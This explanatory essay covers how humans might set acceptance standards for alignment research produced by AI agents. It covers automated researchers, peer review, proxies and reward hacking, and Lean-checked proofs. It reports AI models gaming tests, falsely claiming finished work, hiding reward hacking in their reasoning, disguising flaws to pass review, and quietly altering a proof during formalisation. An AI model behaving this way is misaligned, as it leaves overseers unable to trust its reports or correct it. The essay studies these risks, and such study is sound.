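# Human-built standards for judging alignment research produced by AI

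## What is AI-produced alignment research, and what would a standard for it be?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Alignment research covers training methods that make a model follow instructions and tell the truth, tests that detect when it doesn't, tools for examining what happens inside it, and theory about how more capable systems might behave. Until recently, humans did nearly all of this work. Now some of it is also done by AI agents, which are language models that can run code and work on a task for hours without human input at each step.

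An automated alignment researcher is an agent, or a team of agents, that proposes, carries out and reports alignment research with little human direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes one built on Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked it how a weak model can supervise a strong one, a small-scale version of humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Nine agents each started from a different, loosely worded research direction. An agent could form a hypothesis, test it in a cheap experiment, and train the strong model in full only if the idea held up. It sent the model's predictions to a server that held the right answers and returned a score. Then it read its logs, changed the method and tried again, sharing its findings and code with the other agents. After five days and about $18,000, the agents had produced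 a collection of methods for humans to read, the best of which scored far above anything two of the researchers had managed by hand in a week.

Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the findings. An acceptance standard is a stated rule for when a research claim counts as established. One view is that humans should set these standards before AI-generated claims arrive, as written criteria, benchmarks, formal targets and worked examples. A reviewer who chooses a standard after reading a persuasive result may choose one that favors it, and agents working in parallel around the clock leave little time to debate standards.

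In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that human researchers currently invent the metrics that agents optimise against. They expect agents to start proposing metrics too, and a flaw in an agent's metric would then spread to all the later work that relied on it.

### How much research AI does now

Most of the available figures come from the laboratories. Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed tracking the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of that work. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February. Anthropic reported both numbers itself and used its own models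 to make the ratings.

An outside estimate followed on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, not the share of projects that an agent leads. Its best guess was about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but found that the researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, not replacements.

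These numbers call for some caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular notes that METR's index may also overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. This matters here because both measures describe AI research as a whole, and much alignment research is not easy to verify.

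They do bear on how much time is left for setting standards. Anthropic's early warning line is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. The company said in August that its models had not reached that line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line.

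### Plans to hand alignment research to AI

The plan to have AI do alignment research predates the agents that can carry it out. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set the goal of building an AI system that makes faster and better alignment progress than humans can and then helps align its own successors. In the same year, Leike called such a system a "minimum viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. On this view, humans need to solve only enough of the alignment problem to build an AI they can trust to help with the rest.

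Using AI for alignment research therefore depends on whether humans can tell good assistance from bad. Leike, Schulman and Wu believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help, so they expected human researchers to gradually become reviewers. Their evidence was encouraging but came from much smaller tasks. They had trained a model to criticise its own outputs, and on a summarisation task people found 50% more flaws on average when they could see its criticisms. The criticisms helped even when humans had deliberately written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. However, a reader can check a short summary against its source, and there is no such check for a claim about how a future AI system will behave. Leike, Schulman and Wu also warned that AI assistance could amplify the assistant's own biases.

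OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to solve the alignment problem. The team's first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. This time OpenAI also described how the checking would work. AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems, automated searches would look for bad behaviour and suspicious internals, and the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. A footnote says that a solution includes evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This is only a partial standard, because it specifies who would judge a solution but not what they should look for.

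The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), treats evaluation as one of the main obstacles. He adopts Leike's term for AI that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, and asks why people might fail to get such work out of systems capable of it. One could object that if humans could ever have solved alignment unaided, they must be able to recognise good alignment research. Carlsmith answers that humans judge each other's work partly by where it comes from. A researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to get things right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so people must rely more on inspecting the work itself, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

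Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating experimental alignment research, since further experiments can test its claims. He is least hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. Conceptual research includes threat models, overall strategies and many arguments that a system is safe. The label depends on how people can check the work, not on the talent it took. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in his sense because mathematics and observation could test it. He would automate experimental research first, then use a great deal of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research.

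None of these plans focuses on agreeing on acceptance rules in advance, and they leave that step mostly implicit. OpenAI relied mostly on AI-assisted reviewers, and Carlsmith expects early automated researchers to help build the methods for judging later ones.

### Four kinds of standard

A written criterion states what evidence a claim needs. For example, OpenAI's test with deliberately misaligned models could easily become the criterion that a method for detecting misalignment counts as validated only if it finds the fault in models trained to be misaligned. A usable version would also have to specify details such as how many models to test, how well hidden the fault must be, and how many false alarms are tolerable.

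A benchmark replaces the wording with a number. Wen and colleagues scored their agents on "performance gap recovered", or PGR, which compares the strong model trained under weak supervision with two reference points:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling.

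A formal target is a definition, theorem statement or conjecture written so precisely that a machine can check a proposed proof of it. Carlsmith lists several attempts to give alignment concepts a mathematical form, including a 2024 effort by Paul Christiano and colleagues to define when a model is defendable against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. If such a definition were written in the language of a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof), an agent could submit a proof that some class of models is defendable, and no reviewer would need to trust the agent. Carlsmith still classes this work as conceptual research. The software cannot check whether the definition captures the danger that people care about.

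Worked examples are pieces of research whose quality or outcome people already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects finished after an agent's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, so that the agent cannot recall the answer. Evaluators could give it the meeting notes, code and half-finished documents from such a project and compare what it does next with what the human team did. Examples can also test the judges. Carlsmith proposes planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether AI assistance helps those people do better. Examples don't provide a rule, however, so someone still has to decide whether a new claim resembles them.

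### Which research tasks a standard can reach

How much these tools can do depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, building on Leike's distinction, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. People can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

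Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers all err in the same direction, adding more of them does not average out the error. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether" until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop the idea. Their example from alignment involves a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately given some fault in order to study it. The hard question is how much an experiment on that model reveals about whether the next, more capable AI system is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing an aim of its own.

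Questions like this keep coming up because nobody can measure alignment directly. It would not be safe to put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers therefore measure a proxy, such as the model's score on a test of honesty, and judge how well it reflects the property they care about. PGR is also a proxy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, two small language models stood in for humanity and a superhuman AI, the second about eight times the size of the first.

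A proxy also allows reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Bowkis and colleagues cite an April 2026 finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Research agents do it too. One agent run by Wen and colleagues found that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was often correct, which let it label solutions without learning anything about weak supervision.

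The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which the researcher never works on and uses only to check whether a result generalises. Wen and colleagues took two methods their agents had developed on chat data and applied them to maths and coding data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Such a test reveals a shortcut only if the new data lacks the pattern the shortcut relies on.

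The case for setting standards first therefore depends on two questions that evidence can at least partly answer. The first is whether a criterion, a benchmark, a formal target or a set of worked examples can sort sound alignment papers from wrong ones better than experts reading unaided. The second is whether people can build such standards in time. Writing and testing them takes human labour, and the most informative test would use capable automated researchers, which the standards are supposed to precede.

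## Why might ordinary peer review fail on research done by AI?

In peer review, a few experts read a paper, usually without repeating the work, and judge whether its evidence supports its claims. They also assume that the author was trying to get things right. Carlsmith illustrates why this matters with a police investigator checking an alibi. A suspect, Bob, gives a detailed, consistent account of the night of a murder. The investigator believes him partly because Bob probably couldn't invent that much detail without slipping up. A superintelligence could easily invent it, so the same account from one would be much weaker evidence.

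Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by AI agents weakens review even if no agent means any harm. They worry that a paper could look compelling, contain a serious error and still pass review, and that a developer might then rely on it when deciding that the next model is safe to deploy. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent, and also cases where humans and agents fail to find a solution, since people would at least know that they had failed.

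Bowkis and colleagues attribute many of these errors to training. Developers train agents partly on human judgements of the agents' work, and where those judgements are systematically flawed, agents learn the flaws. Current models already make many mistakes on complex work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, unfinished work that models oversold, and an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so their argument is a forecast that depends on their reasons for expecting the errors to become harder to catch.

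### Optimisation for approval

Human researchers want approval too, but training optimises an agent for it much more directly. Training discourages only the errors that raters spot, so the errors that remain are increasingly the ones that people miss.

Suppose agents submit 200 papers, 100 sound and 100 flawed. Reviewers accept all the sound papers and catch 80 of the flawed ones. They therefore accept 120 papers, and 20 of these, or about 17%, are flawed.

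Now suppose the agents learn from the rejections which kinds of flaw reviewers miss. If all 100 flawed papers come to contain only those flaws, reviewers who are just as skilled as before will accept all 200 papers, and half of those papers will be wrong.

That is the worst case, because an agent can also respond to a rejection by fixing the mistake. The result depends on what happens to the 80 papers that reviewers used to catch:

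| What becomes of the 80 papers | Flawed papers accepted | All papers accepted | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject them, as before | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| Agents fix all of them | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Agents fix half and disguise half | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Agents disguise all of them | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Agents would have to fix at least five in every six of the 80 for the accepted papers to be no worse than they were at the start. The reviewers could not tell whether this had happened, because in each of the last three rows they see 200 papers and find nothing wrong with any of them. They would accept every paper whether 10% or 50% were flawed.

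Whether agents fix flaws or disguise them probably depends on the task. Fixing a bug may be the easiest way to pass if the reviewer runs the code, but if the reviewer can only read an argument, making it more persuasive may be easier than making it correct. There is some experimental evidence of disguise. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Carlsmith cites, found that penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. The training pressure in peer review is similar, although reviewing a paper isn't the same as reading a model's reasoning.

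Bringing in new reviewers would help only if they have different blind spots from the people whose ratings trained the agent.

### Unfamiliar mistakes, volume and arguments that humans cannot follow

Even without any training pressure, an AI could make errors that reviewers miss because humans rarely make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name could infer that it is being tested, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle features, so they could detect a test from wording that no reviewer would check.

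Once someone has noticed this kind of mistake, a written criterion can address it, for example by requiring the researcher to submit everything the tested model could see. People can't write a criterion specifically for a mistake they haven't noticed, but a broad requirement like this one might still expose some of those mistakes.

Reviewing also gets harder as the number of papers grows. Suppose ten reviewers each have 40 hours a week and receive 50 papers a week between them. They can spend eight hours on each paper. If AI agents raise the number to 500, each paper gets 48 minutes. Even if the reviewers still caught the same share of errors, ten times as many would get through. Bowkis and colleagues expect the share to fall, because reviewers in a hurry miss more. They cite a 2012 review of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's suggestions.

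Finally, an argument could be too hard for any human reviewer to evaluate. An agent might defend an alignment method using concepts that humans don't have, or a rule of thumb learned from patterns across vast amounts of data. Even AI assistance might not be enough to help reviewers evaluate such an argument. Carlsmith imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory. He doubts that they would succeed, even with the task split into small pieces and AIs debating the relevant points in front of them. String theorists might have the same trouble evaluating superhuman string theory.

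However, Carlsmith thinks work at the level of top human experts, which is his target, is substantially easier to evaluate than work beyond that level. Arguments that nobody can follow are therefore mainly a problem for later systems, while approval-seeking, odd mistakes and the volume of output could be problems with much earlier ones. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents built from the same model to make related errors, which matters most when someone combines many papers into one conclusion.

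### Why other sciences survive bad judgement

Human judgement about research has often been poor, as the long acceptance of the aether shows. Physics still produced general relativity, quantum mechanics and the standard model of particle physics. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to iteration. Physicists proposed many hypotheses, built on them and revised those that failed. Reviewers in a field like that can miss many errors because later experiments will catch many of them.

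Iteration works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues give psychology as an example and cite the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 attempt to estimate how many of the field's findings other researchers could reproduce. They also note that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise over time. At a given moment, researchers might be unable to tell whether most alignment research is right or wrong.

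Their main reason for not relying on iteration in alignment is that the decisive test isn't safe to run. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin describes tasks with safe outcome-based feedback as ones where you can try something, observe the outcome and update. Improving a model's abilities mostly works like this. If an agent's advice ruins a training run, the developer loses time and money and tries again. But if an agent's error makes an overall safety assessment too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

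This argument is convincing when the decision is whether to deploy a very capable system, but it applies much less to everyday alignment research. Most experiments use models too weak to do catastrophic harm, and a later experiment can correct a misleading one. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that researchers can reliably test alignment methods on such models. They add that misalignment in these models is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive.

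Results from weaker models may not hold for a more capable one, which may have strategies they lacked, such as gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. A method could pass every test on weaker models and fail on the first model able to do this. Keeping the steps between generations small would reduce how far researchers have to extrapolate, but they would still have to extrapolate to each new generation.

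### What experiments can check

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that experiments or formal methods can check, and he divides it into two kinds. In "number go up" work, people mainly ask whether a clear metric improved, such as a model's accuracy at predicting internet text. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was done well, whether an explanation fits the rest of the data, and what new predictions it makes.

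Alignment research includes number-go-up work, normal science, and conceptual research. People can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing. Reducing how often a model cheats on tests can be number-go-up work. Betley and colleagues (2025) did normal science when they found that models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Ideas from conceptual research can also become testable. For example, early writing about deceptive AI was conceptual, but researchers can now test some of its hypotheses on real models.

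Carlsmith is optimistic about normal science mainly because of its track record. Physicists and biologists often ask fuzzy questions about each other's work, yet their fields have made clear progress and reached a lot of consensus. He credits experiments, which keep testing ideas against new data, and formal methods such as mathematics, which people have long been fairly good at checking. Fields with less of either tend to struggle more. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, for instance, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

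By this measure, experimental alignment research is in a good position. Researchers can observe a model's behaviour, inspect its internals and change them directly, and they can run experiments at computer speed. Companies that want AI to do biology, or to improve AI itself, also need to evaluate fuzzy research, so they have a commercial incentive to develop methods that alignment researchers could use. Carlsmith warns that those methods might arrive too late. He also points out that the human track record in science mostly comes from settings without much deliberate sabotage, so it is weaker evidence about scheming AIs.

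Carlsmith suggests several ways automated experimental researchers could improve the judging of conceptual research. They could start in fields where the right answer is known. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and ask physicists from other specialties to reproduce the results with the AI's help. One AI could argue for a true answer and another for a false one, to test whether debate leads an uninformed judge to the truth. For questions about the future, researchers could train an AI only on data up to a certain date and check its forecasts against what happened. They could also build a simulated civilisation, have the AI predict its development, and run the simulation forward to check the prediction.

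The same researchers could also study the agents themselves. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. This inference fails if the model deliberately manipulates the evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about similar methods. Nobody can directly measure how well an ability carries over to a task that nobody can score, and splitting a difficult judgement into parts may leave some parts on which experts still disagree. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment.

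Carlsmith concedes that his experiments are harder to run in philosophy and futurism, the fields closest to conceptual alignment research. If an evaluation method worked well on string theory and forecasting, we would have good reason to trust it more. But someone would still have to judge whether alignment arguments are similar enough to arguments in those fields for the result to carry over, and that judgement is partly conceptual.

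### The neurotransmitter objection

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science depends much more on conceptual work than his categories suggest. The reader had been trying to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals they release to signal each other. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

As far as the reader could tell, the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells. The researchers had assumed that it left mainly because cells reabsorbed it. The reader thought most of it diffused away, so the experiment had accurately measured something other than reabsorption.

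The reader then imagined a scientist who refuses to do any conceptual work and trusts only tests. She repeats both experiments and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, and most of them agree on 10 milliseconds, but the 1-millisecond result keeps recurring. She concludes that biology is messy and that measurements sometimes depend on the method. Replication doesn't help her because the error is in an unwritten assumption. The reader expected some experimental alignment papers to contain the same kind of error.

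Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but repeated that his categories depend on how people can check a claim. If an AI suggested that the chemical was diffusing away, scientists could plausibly test the idea, for example by blocking reabsorption and seeing whether the gap still cleared in 1 millisecond.

The reader answered that this works in only one direction, because people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. The reader had already seen this problem with language models, which sometimes failed to mention that a proposed explanation rested on a confusion. Carlsmith replied that, if the AI isn't scheming, the same difficulty affects research done by AI in other fields, including research that makes AI more capable. He was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder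 than those fields, and the reader roughly agreed that this wasn't one.

### What survives on each side

One can reasonably accept Carlsmith's comparison and still worry about review. Even if biology and alignment are equally prone to hidden assumptions, biologists usually have years to discover them, while a developer about to deploy a more capable model may not. Carlsmith's reply also assumes that somebody has already suggested the alternative explanation, but a reviewer normally has to think of it unaided.

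The exchange also suggests that the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are most likely to be misinterpreted results. Rerunning experiments protects much better against fabricated or careless results, and it leaves agents little to gain from reporting false ones. But a result that holds up every time would still pass even if it didn't mean what the paper claims.

Bowkis and colleagues say that AI-written alignment papers could contain more errors after review than human-written ones, but they have not shown that this is the case. Their argument is weakest for the experimental work that Carlsmith wants to automate first, because a reader who doubts a result can propose another explanation and often test it within days.

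An acceptance standard could treat a paper's result and its interpretation separately. To check the finding that fine-tuning on insecure code can make models misaligned, an independent team could repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the result recurs. For any claim about what this means for future systems, the standard could require the paper to name the most plausible rival explanations and report a test that would distinguish between them. If no such test exists, reviewers would know they were relying on judgement alone.

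## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Mathematics has the strictest acceptance standard of any field, because a proof assistant can check a formal proof so that no one has to trust its author. In 2026 mathematicians began applying this standard to AI-produced proofs that no human had read in full, which provides some evidence of what it does and doesn't guarantee.

### How a proof assistant works

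Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it at Microsoft in 2013, and its users have since built a shared library, Mathlib. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the library has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. New proofs can use any of them.

A user first writes a formal statement and then supplies a proof term, an expression that the software can check against the statement. Here is a very short example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

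```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (both : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨both.right, both.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two claims A and B, if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The second line is the proof term, which splits the proof of "A and B" into its two halves and puts them back in the opposite order. Lean works out what this term proves and compares that with the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, Lean would reject the proof.

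Proof terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand. People write shorter commands, or let an AI write them, and a large program called the elaborator turns the commands into a proof term. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term step by step, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A bug in the elaborator shouldn't let a bad proof through, because the kernel checks whatever the elaborator produces.

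The kernel accepts a few axioms without proof. Lean has three standard ones, including a version of the axiom of choice. Authors can add others, and can even declare the desired theorem an axiom with a single line of code. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then treats the statement as proved and compiles the file with a warning, which lets people sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later. Readers can have Lean list everything a theorem assumes, including added axioms and any "sorry".

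### What people still have to trust

When the kernel accepts a proof, that means only that the proof term establishes one formal statement from a known list of axioms. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that formal statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean itself?

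Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof, and an AI rewarded for accepted proofs might find another. Programmers have therefore written versions of Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

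The underlying logic could also be inconsistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate a logic like Lean's into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets, so anyone who trusts that version of set theory has little reason to distrust the logic.

Compiling is a risk too, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. Buzzard puts AI-generated code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his machine, because the code could in theory delete his files.

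The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, includes a Lean certificate for each result. Scientific American reported that experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but anyone using them to measure AI's ability to do original research would have overestimated it.

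### Two cases from before AI provers

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on the proof and said they were "99%" sure it was correct.

Hales decided to have a computer check his proof. He announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003, before Lean existed, and finished it in August 2014. It took about 20 person-years of work and produced about 500,000 lines of formal proof.

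In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, challenged Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes him as having "some small lingering doubts" about the work. The challenge became the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which a team led by Johan Commelin finished in July 2022. The team made only minor corrections to the proof and simplified it without fully understanding it.

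According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Hales wanted a formal check to convince the world, and Scholze wanted one to convince himself. Both had already worked through their proofs and largely believed them, and the formal check removed the remaining doubt. An AI-produced proof often passes a formal check before anyone understands the argument.

### The AI results of 2026

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. On 4 September Anthropic announced that Claude agents had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, writing 13 million lines in 11 days. That is 26 times the length of the Kepler proof, although AI-written code tends to be longer than necessary. In another project from 2026, people cut an AI's 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat code, so he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for it. Anthropic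 then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

Four days later, OpenAI claimed a new result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), whereas mathematicians already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed rising to infinity in finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to produce a proof that this can happen, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

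The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the Clay Mathematics Institute allows under the terms of its $1 million prize for a solution. On 11 September, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay also promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians interviewed later that month also believed the proof, but that James Maynard of Oxford said it was very hard to extract any understanding from its 166 pages.

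On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, selected from the output of an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Buzzard estimates that around 45% came with some Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. None of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with formal checking catching such errors, but three papers are very little evidence.

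Outsiders have yet to confirm much of the October release. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet worked through his four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel has not endorsed the findings.

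A later claim has been examined more closely. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published the code, about a million lines, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not "claim to fully understand". The result covers only half of the Clay problem.

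### When the formal statement is wrong

A formal statement is faithful if it means what its authors intended. The kernel cannot check this, because it has only the formal version to work with. Here is a statement that looks right:

```
def TwinPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

The statement appears to be the twin prime conjecture, the famous open problem of whether, however far you count, you can still find two different primes at most 2 apart. It uses the squared difference so that the order of the primes doesn't matter.

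But ℕ denotes the natural numbers, which include no negatives, and in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose N is 100. A prover can choose p = 101 and q = 211, and since 101 − 211 counts as 0, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 4. Any two primes above N work if p is the smaller, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. With integers, the difference would be −110 and its square 12,100, so the condition would fail for this pair.

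Buzzard gives an example of an error that makes a theorem false. He states Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, and lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly safe, because the statement has no correct proof and somebody will eventually wonder why. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing appears to be wrong.

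The error can also be in the original problem, as written by a human. One example is problem 124 in Thomas Bloom's online database of Paul Erdős's problems. Terence Tao has pointed out that Erdős stated it in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two, which made that version follow from a known result. Nobody noticed until late 2025, when Boris Alexeev gave the weaker version to Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, and had a Lean proof within hours. The formal statement matched Erdős's text but not the question he had meant to ask.

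A formal proof may also cover only part of a paper. Buzzard counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who accepted every paper with working Lean code would have accepted around 38 main theorems that Lean had not checked.

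Even when the main theorem is right, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot quietly used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

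They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

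This hardly matters for the prize question, since one valid proof is enough, but it would matter to a researcher who built on a lemma from the paper. A sensible acceptance standard would count the theorems in the Lean code as established and send the paper's other claims to ordinary review, as Bastounis and colleagues also recommend.

### Comparing a proof with a statement that humans wrote

Separating the statement from the proof is one way to reduce these problems. With Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, a person writes the theorem in a short file with "sorry" in place of the proof. The author submits the full proof separately. Comparator checks that the two contain the same theorem, built from the same definitions, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The kernel then checks the proof again.

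The most demanding use so far came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines long in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

Their case rests partly on who wrote the statement. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Volunteers put that definition in a file that used only Mathlib, and Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled his code, obtained the same exported proof, and ran several kernels on it. The export contains no code that could interfere with the checking.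 Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

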